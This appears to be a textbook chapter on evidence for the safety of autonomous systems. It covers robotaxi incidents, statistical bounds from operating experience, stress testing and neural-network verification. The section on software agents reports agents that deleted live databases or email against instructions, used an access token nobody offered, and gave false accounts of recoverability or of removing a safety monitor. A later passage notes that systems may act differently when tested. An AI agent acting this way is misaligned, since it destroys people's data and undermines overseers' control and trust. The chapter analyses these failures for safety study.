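Caution can also cause a failure. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

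A queue of this kind grows quickly once demand exceeds capacity. If $a$ requests arrive per minute and staff can answer $c$, the number waiting after $t$ minutes is

$$(a - c)\,t, \qquad a > c$$

Suppose staff can answer 20 requests per minute from cars and normally receive 5, so each car gets an answer almost immediately. If 30 arrive per minute instead, 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the last of them will wait 10 minutes for an answer. Waymo has not published its actual figures.

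The cars may have made each decision as their designers intended. The confirmation rule dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller power cuts. It depended on the unstated condition that few cars would need help at once, but in a citywide power cut they all did. In its effect, this was a capability failure of the whole service, since the cars could no longer do their job. The cause was a rule that suited a small fleet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure of its objective could ask its designer, but this case shows that asking works only while someone is free to answer.

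In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates, as further explanations, that the power cut might have disrupted wireless communication or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspects that companies manage queues of requests badly. Pictures from that day show some robotaxis blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might have meant helping a car that another one was still blocking. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation but does not address the others.

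Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane has reached a minimal-risk condition. Under the usual scale of automation, a level 4 system must be able to reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. He argues that level 3 may be the better label if a Waymo car just pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a check that the company had added for safety. California has since adopted rules for emergencies. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks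 and Transit*, driverless cars must stay out of any area that officials have closed to them, and cars already inside must leave. A car stuck behind other stalled cars could have trouble leaving.

### Two pedestrians

None of Waymo's recent filings involves a death, but on the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The investigators had the car's data, so they could trace what the software did almost step by step.

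The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her as a pedestrian. It labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to work out which way she was moving, so after each change it often treated her as stationary and did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

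With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, because false alarms had been making the car brake hard for no reason. By then the car could no longer have stopped. At about 19 metres per second, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needed

$$\frac{19^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

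and it was about 23 metres away. Hard braking would still have reduced the speed of the impact. But when a collision was no longer avoidable, the design called only for a warning sound and a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The false labels and lost tracks were a capability failure under conditions that the designers should have expected, since people often cross roads away from crosswalks. With the delay, Uber chose to give up some safety in real emergencies for fewer false alarms. It relied on the human operator to compensate, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also stopped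 switching off the emergency braking system built by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, during automated driving.

Five years later, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian through an action meant to improve safety after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

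Cruise explained in its recall report to NHTSA, number 23E-086, that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic after a side impact can prevent another crash, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. Misjudging the collision was a capability failure. The software then competently carried out a useful manoeuvre in the wrong situation, which resembles goal misgeneralisation. But Cruise had designed the car to leave the traffic lane, so there is no reason to suppose that training had produced an unintended goal. The remedy was to make the car remain stationary after similar collisions. Choosing between stopping and pulling over is a general problem in designing fallback behaviour.

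Cruise's filing is unusual because it includes a rate. The company estimated that, before the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range shows how little anyone can infer from a single event, and the estimate came from the company whose cars were under investigation.

The case also shows why incident reports need checking against other records. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, which regulators needed to know about to understand the failure. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, partly because it had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

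### Software agents that delete data

Developers of software agents have no equivalent of the recall filing. The best accounts of incidents usually come from users who lost something and from companies that replied in public. A loss is more likely to be reported this way if it is dramatic and the user has an audience, so counting these accounts is an even worse way to estimate how often incidents happen than counting recalls.

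In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran commands that erased the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

The agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. If so, the deletion began as an attempt to repair a fault that did not exist. But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked, and it may not describe what caused the action. This agent had already given a false account of whether the data were recoverable, and the OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor also gave a false account of its actions. Command logs are much better evidence of what an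 agent did than its answers, though they do not show why.

On the available evidence, the Replit case was a capability failure, because the agent misread the state of the database and did not apply an instruction it had received. A misspecified objective may also have contributed, if training rewarded finished work more reliably than restraint, but nobody outside Replit and its model supplier can check. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

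In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. She had told it to suggest messages to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and it filled the limited space for text that the agent's language model can process at once. The software then condensed the earlier conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait for approval. The agent started deleting messages, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer where it was operating.

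Yue's test had varied the emails but not the amount of text, so it never triggered the step that removed her instruction, and more weeks with the small inbox would not have exposed the problem. This was a distribution shift with an identifiable mechanism, and it caused a capability failure. The agent could still sort and delete email, but it had lost the instruction to ask first.

In April 2026 an AI agent destroyed the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, while working in a test environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web addresses, but it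 also gave permission to delete storage. In about nine seconds, one command removed the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

The agent had assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the test system. It was pursuing the goal Crane had given it, which again points to a capability failure rather than a wrong goal. The unexpected obstacle resembles the broken assumptions in Singh and colleagues' experiments. A failure in those experiments only loses a point, but this agent had a token that let it act on a mistaken diagnosis, and customers' bookings were lost. The agent also went beyond a factual mistake by using a credential that nobody had offered for the task. A person who cared about side effects would have asked first, so the agent's objective may have given them too little weight.

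Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions take effect only after a delay. Like Replit's separate databases, the delay does not depend on an agent understanding or remembering an instruction. It limits the damage whether the cause is a capability failure or a misspecified objective, which is useful when nobody can tell from the incident which it was.

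## Statistical evidence from operating experience

Unlike incident reports, operating statistics can put an upper limit on how often a system fails. This limit takes much longer to become useful for rare failures than for common ones.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the parcel robot has made $n$ deliveries without breaking anything. If it breaks a parcel with probability $p$ on each delivery, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, engineers find the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

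$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After 3,000 clean deliveries, the engineers can put the probability below about 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this bound to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive

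$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, it takes about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles.

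Kalra and Paddock, who considered a fleet of a hundred cars, concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving their cars before release. Fleets have since grown far larger, and Waymo's now drives millions of miles a week. But Waymo's fleet is a public taxi service, so the company gathers most of the evidence after deciding to deploy.

### Software that must almost never fail

The problem predates driverless cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets a requirement as strict as the one often quoted for civil aircraft, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

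Their calculation starts with an observer who has no prior view of the failure rate and watches the software run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system runs for a thousand hours without failure, the odds that it will run for another thousand without failure are only even. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first record a billion, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy of the system.

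A developer's good track record is unlikely to make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far from near-certainty. Combining the track record with a long failure-free test helps only a little.

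A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and only a long run without failures can rule that out. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would almost never appear in tests of a single copy but would appear about once a year across 5,000 copies in use. Large fleets can uncover faults that testing misses, but the public is exposed to them in the meantime.

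### Waymo's injury record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars is Waymo's analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. Waymo counts any crash in which someone inside or outside its car was reportedly injured, however slightly, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
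|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In total, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They also adjusted the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison has no such correction and also shows an 82% lower rate for Waymo.

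The analysis counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them. Comparing its record with one crash in 200 miles would wrongly make it look twice as dangerous.

Waymo's staff did this work, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. They took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. They publish the data so that others can repeat the calculation, but the mileage comes from Waymo alone.

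The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers handled unreported crashes differently, by reading the description of each driverless crash and counting those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That nearly matches Waymo's figure, although this study also had to use Waymo's mileage.

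The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain IIHS's smaller reduction in San Francisco. Different benchmarks may also contribute, because Teoh and colleagues used figures for whole urban areas, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts it serves.

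### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects criticism from several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The exclusion of human freeway driving from Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this objection, but it also means that the 82% figure does not apply to freeways.

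Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that Waymo drives about half of its California miles without passengers, so there is often nobody in the car to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the difference in airbag crashes is just as large. The lack of passengers also cannot explain the 93% difference in crashes that injure pedestrians.

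Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim should include information about the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices, but this does not show how much the staff contribute to the safety record. The crash rate is still a fair measure of the cars and staff together when there are enough staff to answer the cars' requests for help, but there were not enough during San Francisco's power cut.

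Another objection is that average human drivers set a low standard, since some are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo acknowledges that a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but it lacks figures for how many miles such drivers cover. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This benchmark is somewhat harder because the cars are better, but it doesn't adjust for the quality of the drivers.

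The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. Two crashes are too few to show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous. At the human rate, 127 million miles would bring 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more about 47% of the time. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. In one, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into cars waiting at a red light and killed a person in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

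### Good averages and rare conditions

Waymo's low injury rate is compatible with its recalls over school buses, floodwater and construction zones, because an average depends mostly on common conditions. Let $f_c$ be the number of times per mile that a car meets condition $c$, and $q_c$ the probability that it fails there. The overall failure rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_c f_c\, q_c$$

If $f_c$ is tiny, the condition adds almost nothing to the total, even when the car always fails.

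Suppose a certain kind of flooded junction occurs once in 10 million miles. The fleet would meet about 27 of them in 270 million miles. If all 27 led to injury crashes that would not otherwise have happened, Waymo's total would rise from 182 to 209, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink only from 82% to 80%.

Now suppose instead that the cars handled all 27 junctions safely. The zero-failure bound gives

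$$1 - 0.05^{1/27} \approx 0.105$$

so the record is still consistent with a failure in about one encounter out of ten. To bring the limit down to 1%, the fleet would need 298 clean encounters, or about 3 billion miles. Engineers who cannot wait that long have to create the encounters themselves, usually in simulation.

A 10% failure rate at such junctions would matter little if cars met one only once every 10 million miles, because they would then fail there once in 100 million miles. But if the fleet moved to a city where these junctions were 100 times as common, the unchanged cars would fail there once per million miles. If each failure injured someone, this one condition would cause more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars now have from all causes together. The old average would not have predicted this increase.

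There may also be many rare conditions. With 1,000 of them, each occurring once in 10 million miles, a car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average. If cars failed in 10% of these encounters, the fleet would have about 2,700 failures in 270 million miles, and a record of them all would make the overall problem obvious. But each condition would account for only two or three failures, so engineers would have little evidence about which conditions were most dangerous.

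### When past miles stop counting

Waymo's figure pools miles driven under many versions of its software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a faulty update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that it tests each version before release, and that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics.

The mileage needed after a reset depends on whether injuries or deaths are being measured. If a new version had no more than two injury crashes in its first 2 million miles, its injury crash rate would be below the human benchmark with 95% confidence. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a week or less, so estimating a separate injury rate for each major version looks feasible. For deaths, every reset would require another 275 million miles without one, and few versions would stay in use long enough to reach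 that distance. A new fault that appears only in rare conditions could also go unnoticed for as long as the old ones did.

New places raise a similar problem. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the analysis contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. The bounds in the theory of distribution shift do not give a usable prediction for a driverless car. Statistics from each new city would help, but IIHS considers the current US data collection system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only one in the study that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

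The zero-failure bound also treats each mile as a separate trial. Cars in a fleet share software, maps and remote staff, so a single event can affect hundreds of them at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. For such failures, the number of trials is the number of citywide emergencies, which grows with years of service and not with the number of cars. By mid-2026 Waymo had operated for roughly 15 city-years across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. If some type of citywide failure had never happened in that time, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about $3/15$, or one every five years in each city. Doubling the fleet would double the miles without lowering that limit, and twice as many cars could fail together.

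## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Engineers can create a rare condition in a simulator instead of waiting for a fleet to encounter it, but they first have to know which conditions are dangerous. Search programs look for these conditions automatically. For some systems, engineers can also prove that a specified set of situations contains no failures.

### Rewarding a program for causing failures

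In adaptive stress testing, a second program, the tester, controls a simulator's disturbances, the chance events that the system under test has to cope with, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The tester learns by reinforcement learning and is rewarded for making the system fail. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses in a similar way, but adaptive stress testing also favours failures that are likely to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming driver, for example, can swerve into a car's lane too late for any system to react.

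The tester therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulator at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance that the tester chooses, and $E$ is the set of states that engineers have defined as failures. The probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ comes from a model of how often each disturbance occurs in reality. Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward:

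$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total.

Suppose the parcel robot has to cross an aisle used by forklifts. It will crash if a forklift driver ignores a stop line, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It will also crash if the floor is wet and a driver brakes late, each of which has a probability of 1 in 50. Using the natural logarithms of these probabilities, the tester loses 9.2 points for the first crash and 7.8 for the second, so the second scores higher. The bonus for a crash has to be large, because without it an uneventful run in which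 a forklift passes 2 metres away would score about −2, higher than either crash. The miss distance helps before the tester has found any crash, because it shows which runs came close.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Their search program had no access to the internal workings of the software. It controlled only the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. The program searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

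These percentages are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the tester then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find. The causes of the near-collisions are more informative. Some pairs of aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so a pilot who followed an instruction to climb started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate, which brought them closer without separating them vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

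A variant of the method runs two simulators side by side to find encounters in which a new system fails and an old one does not. ACAS X is safer overall than its predecessor, TCAS, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions in large sets of simulated encounters. The search still found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X, compared with 39 that happened only with TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X gave its warning too late because it is designed to reduce unnecessary alerts. Such comparisons are well suited to testing software updates like the Waymo release that made cars drive past school buses.

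A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. In this study, the sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the tester could not discover what happens after a false altitude reading or when a pilot ignores the advice. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the tester found are even rarer in reality than the model predicts. When a search finds no failures, engineers cannot tell whether none exists or the tester missed one.

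The tester also finds only what engineers have defined as a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for ACAS X. The paper lists a tighter definition of failure as further work. If any contact counts, a tester can earn its reward by making a pedestrian walk into a stationary car. It also gets no reward for finding cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone if only collisions count. AGNI, which searches for broken assumptions in software agents' plans, defines failure more clearly but does not estimate how likely each change is.

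### From a search to a failure rate

A list of possible crashes does not show how often they will happen. The obvious way to find out is to simulate encounters at their natural frequencies and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the typical relative error after $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) points out that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 by random sampling, with a relative error of 1%, takes about 10 million runs. Crashes are usually much rarer than 1 in 1,000.

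Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. If a situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in reality and $q(x)$ in the simulator, each failure in that situation counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure. The estimated rate over $N$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of this estimate over many repetitions is the true rate, provided that every situation that can cause a failure in reality can also occur in the simulator.

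Suppose a forklift driver cuts a corner in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and the parcel robot then crashes 20% of the time. If it never crashes otherwise, the true rate is 2 crashes per 100,000 crossings. A thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no crash. Engineers instead make the driver cut the corner in half of the runs and see about 100 crashes. Each counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a crash, so the estimate is

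$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.00002$$

which is the right answer, with a typical error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need around 5.6 million runs to be as accurate.

It is hard to choose which situations to make more common. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that an ideal choice would remove the random error, but making it requires already knowing the failure rate. A search such as adaptive stress testing can help identify where to concentrate the runs, but if it misses a cause, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a falling pallet also causes a crash in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and the engineers leave pallets at their natural frequency. About nine times out of ten, a set of 1,000 runs will contain no falling pallet. The estimate will then be close to 2 per 100,000, although the true rate is 12.

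Another method, called splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. Suppose a forklift comes within 2 metres in 1 crossing out of 100. Engineers start new runs from those moments and find that 1 in 50 leads to a gap of less than half a metre, and 1 in 10 of those leads to a crash. Multiplying the three rates gives 2 crashes per 100,000 crossings, as before. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reports tests in which a version of this method did better than both plain simulation and importance sampling.

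More simulation runs reduce only the random error. If drivers cut the corner in 1 of every 2,000 crossings, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, yet the simulation's estimated error will still be about 10%. If the real robot also brakes worse than the simulated one and crashes in 40% of these cases, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Wrong assumptions about which events occur together can cause even larger errors. Two events that each happen once in 1,000 crossings coincide once in a million if they are independent, but once in 2,000 if the first causes the second half the time. Records from real operation can help correct these figures, since late braking and cut corners are much more common than crashes.

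### Proving that a network never gives a certain answer

A proof covers every input in a region, including those that were never simulated. But it requires a definition of correct behaviour, and *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that this makes it infeasible to prove a whole driverless car correct. Its example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Correct behaviour is easier to define for a component with few inputs and a narrow job.

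The standard example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its developers had stored its decisions in a 2-gigabyte table, then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Earlier certification relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave differently in situations that fall between the simulated ones.

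A property consists of an input region $X$ and a set of allowed outputs $Y$, with the claim that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A program called a verifier looks for an input that breaks the rule. It returns either such an input, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

A miniature network shows how this works. Let the parcel robot's braking force depend on the distance $d$ to the nearest forklift, in metres:

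$$b = \max(0,\, 4-d) - \max(0,\, 1-d)$$

The property to prove is that braking, $b$, is at least 2 whenever the forklift is within 2 metres. Over that whole region, the first term is at least 2 and the second is at most 1, which guarantees only that $b \ge 1$. The verifier then splits the region at 1 metre. Below 1 metre, the first term is at least 3 and the second is at most 1, so $b \ge 2$. Between 1 and 2 metres, the first term is at least 2 and the second is zero, so $b \ge 2$. Together, the two cases prove the property for all of the infinitely many distances within 2 metres. The proof does not cover a forklift 3 metres away, where braking falls to 1.

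Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these $\max(0, \cdot)$ nodes, known as ReLUs. Each node can be on or off, which gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that splits a node into its two cases only when it has to. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. Earlier verifiers had handled only networks about a tenth as large. The table gives results for seven of the ten properties. Reluplex proved the other three, each for the single network it concerned.

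| Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation | "Clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 networks |
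| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, last instruction "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network |

The last counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 turned out to show acceptable behaviour. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction even when the other aircraft is far away, so the error was in the property rather than the networks.

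### What verifiers can handle now

The first property in the table took Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours per network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The best tools use a more refined version of the method in the braking example, calculating bounds on the output and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose.

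Verifiers can also handle much larger networks if the questions are narrow enough. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Those properties concerned limited changes to the pixels of particular images. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the same tool settled only 123 of 200 questions, so a network's design matters as well as its size.

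One set of questions dealt with distribution shift, specifically whether a classifier of handwritten digits still gives the right answer when the digits are slanted. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. A second neural network generated the slanted digits, so the proofs cover only the slants that network can produce and do not apply to digits in an unfamiliar handwriting style.

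Regions of inputs are harder to define for language. In another set, a language model converted sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network sorted the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Each property covered a box of numbers around a sentence and its paraphrases. The best tools proved 418 properties and found 662 counterexamples. The counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that supplied its inputs.

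A verifier can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so on one question. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. The designers of that set had removed most questions with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

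### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a correct proof about an ACAS Xu network covers only the instruction the network gives, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. In the three-aircraft encounters, for example, the aircraft came too close even though every simulated pilot obeyed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees to AI systems' effects on the world. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

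In a small example from the 2026 competition, verifiers settled 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a drone stable. The researchers who set the questions had replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates it, so the proofs hold for the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Tests are informative only if they resemble the conditions of use, and powerful AI is likely to change those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped to reduce that figure to below 0.4%.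 The comparison is encouraging, but engineers can list the loads on a bridge much more easily than the situations a general-purpose AI system will meet.

The main objections to such guarantees are older than the proposal or apply to formal methods in general. The most serious concerns the world model. If a proof limits the probability of harm to $\varepsilon$ whenever the model is right, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{model wrong})$$

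If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the limit is just over 1%, and a stricter proof would hardly lower it. Lehman and colleagues argue that the mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out the unanticipated, and their criticism applies here too.

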